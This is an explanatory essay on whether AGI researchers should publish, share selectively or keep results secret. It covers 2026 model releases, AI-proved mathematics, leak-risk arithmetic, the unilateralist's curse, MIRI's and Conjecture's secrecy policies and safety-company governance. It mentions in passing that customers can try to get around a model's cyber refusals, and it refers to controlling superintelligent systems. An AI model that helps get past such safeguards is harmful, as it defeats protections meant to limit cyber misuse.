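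OpenAI restricted particular abilities of GPT-6 Astra instead of the whole model. On 1 September 2026, it classed Astra as its first model at the "Critical" level for cyber risk. Two days later, it began offering the model to a limited set of organisations, before extending it to paying ChatGPT users. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI said only a small group of testers would get the full cyber abilities. It planned to expand access and loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

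OpenAI's approach lets many more people benefit from the model, but its safety depends on the refusals. Every customer can try to get around them, whereas an outsider had to break into Mythos Preview before asking it anything. Neither approach stops customers from training another model on the answers. Under either approach, outside researchers also learn less about a model's inner workings than they would from its weights. A developer could give selected researchers deeper access to study those workings, as Shevlane suggests.

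### Outputs without methods

A laboratory can publish what a model produces and keep the model private. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published abridged summaries of its reasoning for ten of the groups. OpenAI gave no release date for the model. It had already published some mathematics from unreleased models, including the disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős mentioned in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*.

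Mathematicians had advised OpenAI on the release. The company first approached several of them about joining an advisory board, but they instead set up an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). Its nine members are unpaid and have no power over any company's decisions. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*, the group urged companies to publish important results promptly, to disclose the model, prompts and computing used, and not to turn the results into marketing.

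OpenAI followed only part of that advice. It published estimates of the computing used, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that it withheld the prompts and the model's name. The prompts may not matter much to a rival, since the ability is mostly in the model. The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* cites a Scientific American report that nearly all the results came from one agent answering a single prompt. In AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), the mathematicians ask laboratories to stop testing advanced problems on models that other scientists can't use. Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) points out that advising OpenAI didn't mean endorsing its proofs.

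Outsiders can check many of the proofs without the model. By late November, about 42% of the main results had a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest depend on human readers. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers less than 24 hours after releasing them. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and affected the other two, and that OpenAI revised 14 more.

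Those 17 papers are about 2% of the total, but nobody has checked all the others, so the real share with errors could be much higher. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some to have possibly serious mistakes. He also wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve. That is a good idea because readers would learn a lot about the model's weaknesses, though a company might withhold the list for the same reason.

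This was still much better than OpenAI's announcement in September that a model had solved more than 100 open problems, without saying which ones. Competitors learned what was possible, but mathematicians had nothing to check.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. He published a four-page note and roughly 17 million lines of Lean code, but no ordinary written proof. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, he said a printed proof would be far too long for any human to check.

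The next day, the developers and users of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, said they had "full confidence" in the proof. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they describe four checks:

1. Experts had already examined the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. Dozens of people had compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
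4. Several proof checkers, some by outside programmers, accepted the exported proof.

unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) adds that Sutherland's checks also covered a more general version of the hypothesis for a family called Dirichlet L-functions, though not for every L-function.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a $1 million prize for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that a solution must first be published, survive at least two years of scrutiny and win general acceptance. The proof appears to be correct, but mathematicians have only begun to understand why it works.

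It is less clear which version of Claude produced the proof. Head Topics' *Anthropic researcher says Claude AI produced a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* reports that Anthropic credited an unreleased version with a smaller result on the hypothesis in August. Anthropic declined to comment on the November proof for Eisenstadt and Metz's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic researcher claims AI helped solve 150-year-old Riemann hypothesis*. Alpöge made his discovery late on 15 November, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but appears to have delayed publication for commercial reasons until after Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November.

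A formal proof is well suited to publication without the method that produced it, because readers can check the proof without trusting its author or using the model. Few results in AGI research can be checked this way. If a laboratory announces that a secret training method makes its models honest, no proof checker can verify the claim, so outsiders need to see the models, data and tests.

Publishing outputs can also start a race. OpenAI reportedly worked on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluids, after hearing that rivals were close to solving it. Willison (2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao's warning that even a rumour about someone's work can now prompt a huge AI effort to solve the problem first, which gives researchers a reason to stop sharing promising directions. An AGI researcher has the same reason to worry about telling people what she is working on, even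 if she shares no details.

Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on that problem with AI tools, also alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this. Whether or not the allegation is true, a researcher who puts an unpublished result into a company's AI assistant has given that company a copy and should count it as a recipient.

### Choosing the recipients

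In software security, the obvious people to tell about a flaw are those who maintain the program. The Partnership points out that AI often has no equivalent. Someone who finds a way to make realistic fake videos might tell people who work on detecting them, but anyone can claim to do that work. Checking the claims takes time and may lead to accusations of favouritism, and asking around for the right people reveals that something has been found.

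A useful recipient can do something with the result that the discoverer can't, such as fix a flaw, test a safety method or find a mistake. The discoverer also has to believe that the recipient would keep the result secret, store it safely and not build a dangerous system with it. Stated opinions are a poor guide to how a recipient will behave. Fermi thought secrecy about fission was absurd, but he kept the carbon measurement to himself when a colleague asked him to. Past conduct that involved some personal sacrifice seems like better evidence.

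Official vetting can reject trustworthy people and approve spies. In 1940 American army intelligence advised against employing Fermi and Szilard on secret work. Szilard had been campaigning for secrecy, and both men became central to the American project. Fuchs passed his security checks and gave the Soviet Union the bomb designs.

The number of recipients matters as much as their character. If each of *N* recipients has an independent probability *p* of letting the result reach an irresponsible group while secrecy still matters, then

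chance of a leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*N*</sup>

If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking the research, the chance of at least one leak among 20 recipients is 33%. Selective sharing stopped being better than withholding in the earlier example when the chance of a leak reached 25%, so the discoverer could tell at most 14 recipients.

| Chance that each recipient leaks | Leak risk with 5 recipients | With 20 | With 50 | Most recipients below a 25% risk |
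|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 39% | 28 |
| 2% | 10% | 33% | 64% | 14 |
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 92% | 5 |

Halving each person's leak risk allows about twice as many recipients for the same total risk, so training recipients to store files securely may do more good than debating whether to add a fifteenth. A single recipient with a 20% chance of leaking adds as much risk as eleven with a 2% chance each.

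Each new recipient adds less risk than the one before, because the result may already have leaked. If each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, the first adds 2 percentage points of risk and the hundred-and-first adds only about 0.3. A list of a hundred people therefore has most of the risk of publication without most of its benefits. A discoverer who wants that many readers should probably consider whether she could publish the result, and if she couldn't, the list should be much shorter.

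The formula assumes that leaks are independent, which is often wrong. Fifty people who read a document on one badly protected server share the risk of a single break-in, and colleagues at one company may all face pressure from the same boss. In such cases, removing a few recipients barely reduces the risk, and the problem with the server or the company needs to be addressed instead.

Stricter vetting reduces the chance of admitting an irresponsible researcher but also excludes more of the responsible ones. Suppose, in an invented example, that 90 responsible and 10 irresponsible researchers apply for access. A loose check admits 90% of the responsible applicants and 20% of the irresponsible ones, or 81 and 2 people on average. A strict check admits 40% and 2%, or 36 and 0.2 on average. The strict check lowers the chance of admitting at least one irresponsible researcher from 89% to 18%, but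 it turns away an average of 45 more responsible researchers who could have helped.

The loose check is better if each irresponsible researcher does less than 25 times as much harm as each responsible one does good. This is much more likely for a safety test than for a powerful training method.

The form of release can limit the harm from these mistakes. The discoverer can revoke someone's access to a hosted model, monitor how they use it and give them more access as they earn trust, but she can't take back ideas, code or weights once she has shared them. So it makes sense to share those only with people she knows well, and to let less familiar researchers start with access that she can withdraw.

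### What researchers have recommended

The Partnership on AI published six recommendations in 2021. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to discuss its likely consequences openly. It asked research leaders to consider those consequences earlier and to praise staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for evaluating risky papers. These steps would help a researcher notice a problem while she still has choices, but they wouldn't help her decide whom to trust. Several participants in the exercise that Leibowicz and colleagues describe thought it might be better not to start some projects than to finish them and hide the results.

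Researchers disagree about what to do with existing results. After that exercise, in March 2019, 20 of them answered a short survey. Openness in almost all cases, review before publication, and sharing among trusted groups each had significant support. The sample was tiny and unscientific. Later that year, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed 524 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and a strong majority thought institutions should review work for possible harms before publishing it.

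A much larger survey seems to support openness. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) analysed 4,260 responses from June and July 2024 and found that most researchers wanted advanced AI models to be open source. Only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI, while 11% named malicious use.

That finding doesn't contradict the support for review, because a researcher can want most models to be open and still want someone to check the dangerous ones. The survey didn't define "open source", and only about 5% of the people invited completed it. Like the AI Impacts survey, it probably reached too few researchers at companies that had stopped publishing. All three surveys took place before the 2026 models came out, which might have changed some researchers' views.

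The 20 researchers in 2019 did agree that if the field restricted publication, it should adopt common rules rather than let each organisation set its own. A careful laboratory would then be less likely to lose credit or customers to a careless one. But in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each followed their own rules when Anthropic chose who would receive Mythos Preview and OpenAI chose who would test Astra's full cyber abilities.

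## Working and deciding inside a safety-focused organisation

A researcher who can't tell whom to trust with a result could join a group that has already chosen its members carefully, and let the group decide. The commenter who favoured controlling results gave Burfoot this advice in the discussion of *Preface to a Proposal for a New Mode of Inquiry*.

### The proposal of 2010

The commenter told Burfoot that he could work on AGI responsibly by joining the Singularity Institute, the Future of Humanity Institute (a research centre at Oxford that Bostrom directed) or another group with a responsible approach. If none suited him, he could start his own. An existing group would probably put him on a long probation and watch for signs that he might do something irresponsible once he knew its secrets. It would share its insights with him only after he had passed and committed to the group for life.

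The commenter would have checked mainly whether the candidate was willing to make choices that were bad for the world but good for their reputation or some other personal goal. This check is sensible because scientists build their reputations by publishing.

But this was an outsider's guess at how such groups worked. The Singularity Institute had rejected the commenter's application for a visiting fellowship and a later offer to work there for free. Its actual programme was more relaxed. *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis*, an advertisement, describes how 15 LessWrong readers had spent the previous summer in a big house in Santa Clara, and invites others to work on projects that include "non-dangerous aspects of the foundations of AI". The institute seems to have managed the risk by giving visitors harmless work, which made a lifelong promise unnecessary.

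The main attraction of joining a safety-focused organisation is that members can use one another's results without publishing them. In Salamon's analogy, careful researchers have to reach differential equations before careless ones learn algebra. A researcher who discovers some algebra and tells nobody does not advance that goal, but if she shares it within a careful group, her colleagues can build on it. They can also find her mistakes and talk her out of publishing something she would regret.

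In a later LessWrong discussion, a supporter of the institute added that a small, well-chosen team could abandon a line of research if it couldn't show that the work was safe. A critic replied that such a team's proof of safety might be wrong. Cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice. Safety is harder to define than security, and colleagues who share a mistaken definition won't correct one another.

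How much joining matters also depends on whether developers can add safety to a system late. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records a meeting between leaders of the institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and some of its critics. Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder, said he had never had much hope of handing a random AGI project that was about to destroy the world results that would make its AI safe. He thought the project would need to have been careful from the beginning. If he was right, safety insights are useful mainly to careful groups, and a researcher who has some should work with one.

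Jacob Steinhardt, one of the critics, thought that the more technical work researchers do on safety, the later in development a project can add it. Published methods might therefore help even a project that began carelessly. Learning from human feedback gives this view some support, because developers apply it to models already trained to predict text. It is much less clear that such a method would be enough for AGI.

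The lifelong commitment is the weakest part of the proposal. The Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024. The Singularity Institute moved from building a community to mathematics, then to experiments with software, and in 2024 it made policy and public communication its main work. Someone who joined either group for life in 2010 would have lost their employer or found it doing something quite different. The commitment was meant to protect the group's secrets, which people take with them when they leave. A lasting promise of confidentiality would protect those secrets without tying anyone to one employer, though it can also stop former staff from warning the public.

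### One publication is enough

Suppose five groups discover the same harmful result, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that all five keep it secret is 0.9⁵, or 59%. There is therefore a 41% chance that at least one publishes it, making it available to everyone.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise whenever each of several people can take a step that affects everyone. As with leaks, the chance that somebody takes the step grows with the number of people, but here nobody is careless or breaks a promise. Everyone wants what is best for the world, and the most optimistic person decides whether the step is taken.

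The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value, so every other bidder thinks the winner may have paid too much (Armstrong, 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

Bostrom and colleagues give the hydrogen bomb as one example. In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy let a small elite set policy without public scrutiny. They worked out the mechanism and published it, although they knew this might help other countries build the weapon.

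The unilateralist's curse is worst for results that are only moderately harmful. In Bostrom and colleagues' model, each group estimates the value of publishing with a random error that follows a bell curve. If the true value is one standard deviation below zero, each group has a 16% chance of thinking it positive, and the chance that at least one of five groups publishes is 58%. If the true value is two standard deviations below zero, the chance that at least one publishes drops to 11%. So groups are fairly likely to agree about an obviously dangerous result, but much less likely to agree about a training method with uncertain effects, and most AGI results are of the second kind.

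Probably the best argument for joining an organisation is that its members can decide together whether to publish. Suppose each of the five groups has ten researchers who know the result, and each of the 50 has a 10% chance of misjudging it. If they all decide for themselves, the chance that somebody publishes is 99.5%. If each group makes one decision that its members respect, the chance falls to 41%, even if the group is no wiser than a single member. If the five groups took a majority vote and all kept to it, the chance would be below 1%.

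These figures assume that the groups' mistakes are independent. Groups that read the same papers and hire from the same universities will often make the same mistake. If they always made the same mistakes, the chance of publication would stay at 10%, but a vote wouldn't lower it.

### Deciding without a vote

The people who could publish a result may not know about each other, and looking for them can reveal the result. Bostrom and colleagues advise a researcher in this position to imagine that her decision matters, which means that everyone else who found the result has kept quiet. She should then ask whether she would still want to publish, given that they all apparently judged it too dangerous.

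In one version of the model, good and bad results are equally common, and errors in the estimates vary as much as the true values. Two groups should then each publish only if the estimated value is at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four groups, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. A researcher who thinks a result is only slightly better published than withheld should therefore withhold it if several others probably have it.

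This advice is the opposite of the argument that she should go ahead because someone else will publish the result anyway. Both arguments can be sound. She gains little by waiting if the other groups are careless and about to publish. But if they are careful and have had the result for a year, their silence is evidence that she has missed something. She needs to know something about the other groups to tell which argument applies, and she will probably learn more about them inside an organisation than alone.

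Bostrom and colleagues show that even an arbitrary rule, such as letting only the tallest person decide, would remove the bias towards publishing, because one person's errors are as likely to be too cautious as too bold. They prefer less arbitrary rules, such as following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how such a vote would go. In 1974, American microbiologists paused research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for continuing.

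The LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* objects to the common view that the unilateralist's curse affects any set of independent decision-makers. In its formal model, people who allow for their own fallibility largely avoid the problem. This result is consistent with Bostrom and colleagues' thresholds, but a researcher who has just spent two years on a discovery may find them hard to apply well.

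### When groups are too cautious

A group can make the opposite mistake if each member has a veto. Suppose publishing a result would be good, but each of five reviewers independently has a 10% chance of wrongly objecting. If one objection stops publication, the result has a 41% chance of staying secret. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse. The physicists' secrecy pact of 1939 needed nearly everyone's cooperation, and Joliot-Curie's refusal was enough to end it.

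The table shows how often five independent reviewers would make the wrong decision under different rules.

| Result and reviewers | Any one reviewer may publish | Majority decides | All must agree to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful result, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of thinking it safe | 41% | 0.9% | 0.001% |
| Useful result, and each reviewer has a 10% chance of thinking it harmful | 0.001% | 0.9% | 41% |
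| Useful result, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of thinking it harmful | 8% | 68% | 99% |

A majority vote works very well when most reviewers are reliable. In the last row, the reviewers share a bias towards secrecy, and voting makes the outcome worse. The best rule in that case is to let anyone publish, because one person who sees past the bias is enough to get the work published.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss a real case like this, Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States. Most other people with access presumably thought he shouldn't leak them, so if he had imagined a vote among them, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that he could have imagined a wider vote that included people without access. They also admit that much of what people now consider progress came from mavericks who ignored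 their contemporaries, though successful mavericks may be easier to remember. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, uses this admission to argue that unilateral action has usually helped.

The historical record is consistent with the arithmetic. If people in the past were too deferential for other reasons, the curse may have brought them closer to the right amount of boldness. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that scientists no longer have this bias, because they win prizes for being first. That was plausible for academic science in 2016. In AI companies, employees now risk their jobs by publishing without permission, and their managers have commercial reasons to refuse it. So inside a company, the case for deferring to colleagues is fairly strong when the result is a training method, but much weaker when it is evidence that the company's own model is dangerous.

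The choice of voters also matters. Bostrom and colleagues point out that some people are unable to take a step only because they thought it was a bad idea and so never acquired the means. Many researchers who think nobody should build AGI have turned down jobs at the laboratories trying to build it. A laboratory's staff are therefore probably more optimistic about its work than equally well-informed people elsewhere, and a vote among the staff leaves out the researchers who turned down jobs there.

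### Internal rules at MIRI and Conjecture

Around the end of 2012, the Singularity Institute decided case by case what to publish. Its director said he was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to discuss one piece of research. The institute discussed low-risk questions publicly and hoped to build relationships with leading AGI researchers so it could share safety work with them. The director also said the institute's own AGI design probably wouldn't be ahead of anyone else's, which makes the secrecy seem somewhat unnecessary.

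In 2018 MIRI began keeping most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. Nate Soares, then its executive director, explained the policy in *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018). He described the aim of the research as "deconfusion", or learning to think about a subject without accidentally talking nonsense. He wanted to understand what it means to aim a powerful AI at a goal before anybody built one.

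Soares couldn't predict whether such an understanding would also make AI more powerful. He thought MIRI's insights might be like interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound so that rounding errors can't grow unnoticed. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and MIRI should share insights of that kind widely. But they might instead be like probability theory, which can't sort pictures of cats by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. In that case, publishing them might speed up AGI, perhaps years later.

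He also argued that secrecy helped researchers think. Several had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because they didn't yet know whether the ideas were dangerous. When MIRI set up rooms and retreats where everyone knew that nothing would leave without a tedious approval process, researchers reported thinking more freely, since they could have an idea first and worry about publishing it later. This is the most original part of the case for closed research, but the only evidence is what MIRI's staff said about their own thinking.

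Soares acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit people, attract donations and get useful comments from outsiders, and that other researchers would progress more slowly without its insights. He expected these disadvantages to be substantial but thought MIRI's half-formed ideas weren't much use to others yet. He compared them to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned Faraday's discoveries into equations. The comparison also counts against him, since Maxwell needed to read Faraday to write the equations.

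The Axios article *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* called MIRI the first prominent organisation to stop openly publishing all its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that MIRI's experiment was useful "if only so that it generates data" about the consequences. Ben Pace, commenting on LessWrong under Bensinger (2018), *On MIRI's new research directions*, thought the policy was bad for building the field but sensible for doing the research.

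Two years later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) reported limited progress on the research its leaders had been most excited about, and MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced that MIRI was scaling that research back. *MIRI 2020 Updates and Strategy* on LessWrong quotes Soares as writing that the work had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

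This doesn't show that secrecy caused the failure, since the work was extremely speculative and most research of that kind fails even when it is done openly. But because MIRI didn't publish the details, outsiders can't tell whether they would have spotted the problem sooner, and anyone with a similar idea may have to repeat the mistake. The secrecy may not have prevented much harm either, since language models improved enormously in the following years without any obvious help from this kind of theory.

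In 2017 Yudkowsky listed six things a project building AGI would need, and MIRI published the list in 2022. Besides trustworthy leaders, strong security, a commitment to the common good, the right attitude to alignment and enough resources, he included "research closure", the ability to keep discoveries from leaving the project. Otherwise, another group could take the same methods and run them without the safety work. This requirement makes sense only alongside the others, because a project with research closure and untrustworthy leaders would be worse than an open one.

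Conjecture, a London start-up that works on AI safety, published an information-hazard policy in 2022. The policy sorted information into secret, private and public. Only named people could know secret information, and only members of a specified group could know private information. These limits reduce leaks, but colleagues who don't know about a project can't check it, and having colleagues check the work was one of the reasons for joining.

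Researchers might get some of the benefits without becoming employees. Under one proposal, a group of safety laboratories would open a shared private research space to independent researchers, who would sign confidentiality agreements and accept limits on publishing. The laboratories would in effect have a larger research team without paying its salaries. The person who suggested this thought it might fail because academics need to publish, so the scheme would mostly attract the small number of independent researchers, and because each extra person would add some risk of a leak.

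### Do safety-focused companies keep their purpose?

When OpenAI started in December 2015, it strongly encouraged its researchers to publish their work and promised to share any patents with the world. Its leaders soon had private reservations. In January 2016, Sutskever wrote to Musk and other founders that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. He took "open" to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it was "totally OK to not share the science". OpenAI released this email in 2024, during a legal dispute with Musk.

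OpenAI published a milder version of the view in its 2018 Charter. As Axios quoted it, OpenAI expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". In 2023, Sutskever publicly disowned the company's earlier openness. Fox Business quotes his prediction that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. As of 2026, many researchers still disagree with him.

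Publishing early and closing later is one of the strategies Bostrom discussed, so OpenAI's retreat from openness isn't good evidence that it abandoned its purpose. But it is worrying that somebody who joined in 2016 because of the public promise couldn't have known what the founders were telling one another.

The Charter also made the unusual promise that if another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. This would reduce the pressure to race, but OpenAI decides which projects qualify. In late 2026 it was still competing with Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees had founded in 2021 because they wanted a company more focused on safety.

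The most direct test of OpenAI's structure came in November 2023. Its nonprofit board, whose duty was to humanity rather than investors, dismissed Altman, the chief executive, and said he had not been consistently candid with it. The board was supposed to rely on employees in an emergency, but more than 700 of about 770 threatened to leave for Microsoft unless it resigned, and Altman was back within five days. Many may have sincerely thought the board was making a terrible mistake, since it explained its decision badly. They were also about to sell shares in a deal valuing the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was in doubt without Altman.

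Six months later, Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI. They had led its team for controlling future superintelligent systems, and the company had promised that team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its remaining members to other groups.

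Anthropic's own central promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that pledge in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model predicts this sort of change, because a team with a small lead loses the race if it is careful. There is also a decent argument for the new policy, which is that the world might be no safer if Anthropic paused alone and a less careful company overtook it. But a pledge that applies only when a company has a comfortable lead is weakest in a close race, when the danger is greatest. Employees who joined because of the original pledge also had no way to enforce it.

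Anthropic still cares about safety. It has delayed training to improve security, held back a model and invited outside evaluators, and in September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. The company seems to have the same goals as in 2021, but to have concluded that it can achieve less of them alone.

Sutskever tried to avoid these pressures altogether. In June 2024 he, Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy founded Safe Superintelligence, whose first and only product would be a safe superintelligence. They said this would protect the work from short-term commercial pressure. By April 2025 investors valued the company at $32 billion, although it had no product and had revealed almost nothing about its methods.

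The plan was already under strain by the end of that year. Gross left for Meta in the summer. In November, Sutskever said in an interview that he had come to see more value in releasing AI gradually, because people find it hard to prepare for something they have never seen. His reasoning is close to Kokotajlo's argument against training AGI in secret. The company's original plan would have protected its staff from customers' demands, but it would also have kept the public from learning anything until very late.

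### What an employee gives up

A safety researcher at a company that builds AGI may speed up its development, partly because safety and capability work are often inseparable, and partly because a respected safety team helps the company recruit engineers and reassure customers. How much she adds depends on who would otherwise have the job. If the company would have hired somebody nine-tenths as productive, her joining adds only a tenth of her output to its progress. The same is true of her safety work, unless she would do things that the other person wouldn't, such as object to a launch.

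A researcher's pay can also make it harder for her to object. Technology companies usually pay partly in shares that employees earn over several years. If a researcher is due $4 million of shares over four years and resigns in protest after two, she gives up $2 million. If her protest succeeds in slowing the company down, the shares she keeps may also lose value. She can sincerely believe that money doesn't affect her judgement and still find the arguments for staying slightly more convincing each year. Anthropic's employees have had more reason to watch the share price since the company's shares began trading in November 2026.

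In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he expected to lose about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and said it wouldn't take back anyone's shares. Anthropic admitted the same year that some of its severance agreements had also forbidden criticism, and said it wouldn't enforce those terms.

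Confidentiality is harder to avoid, because a group that shares secrets needs its members to keep them. But an agreement that stops an employee from publishing a training method may also stop her from explaining why she thinks a model is unsafe. California's frontier AI law helps a little. It protects employees who assess or manage the most serious risks if they report a catastrophic danger to the authorities or to certain people inside the company, but it doesn't give them a general right to tell a newspaper.

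The hardest problem to fix is that leaders usually decide what counts as responsible. An organisation that checks recruits for irresponsibility will tend to hire people who agree with its leaders. In an early LessWrong discussion, one critic accepted that secrecy might be justified near the end of the race to AGI, but thought the people trusted with it should first meet very high standards of judgement and integrity. He didn't think the Singularity Institute's staff had met them. The 2010 proposal has recruits spend years proving themselves to the group, with no requirement for the group to do the same for them.

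A recruit can reverse some of this before joining. She can ask which decisions the leaders have let someone else overrule, whether former employees may criticise the organisation, and what happened the last time safety cost it a lot of money. She can also keep enough savings to leave. If the organisation can't answer her questions, it may still be sincere, but she would be relying on its sincerity alone.

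### Staff influence in 2026

Employees can sometimes change what a company does. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The OpenAI staff who brought back Altman in 2023 were even more effective. In both cases, a large part of the workforce asked for one specific thing that managers could grant quickly.

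In early September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, and his warning is more credible because he gave up that equity. Several well-known AI researchers then publicly supported his warning. Staff also tried to influence the industry through the open letter "Pacing the Frontier".

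Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, days after Coxon resigned, but the timing is only weak evidence that staff prompted the essay. Amodei gave other reasons, namely the attack on Hugging Face and the speed of recent progress, and a chief executive doesn't usually write a three-step global plan in a few days. The letter and the essay have nearly identical titles, which suggests that some staff and managers wanted similar things but doesn't show who persuaded whom.

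In the following weeks, the companies' concrete promises were about outside evaluators. Anthropic didn't restore the pause pledge it had dropped in February, and neither it nor OpenAI gave staff a vote on training or releasing a model. Coxon and the letter's supporters may have made it easier for their leaders to talk about slowing down, which is useful in an industry where people had been afraid to do so. By November, though, employees who told Axios that some of the models they worked on were too unsafe were still speaking anonymously, presumably because they feared the consequences of using their names.
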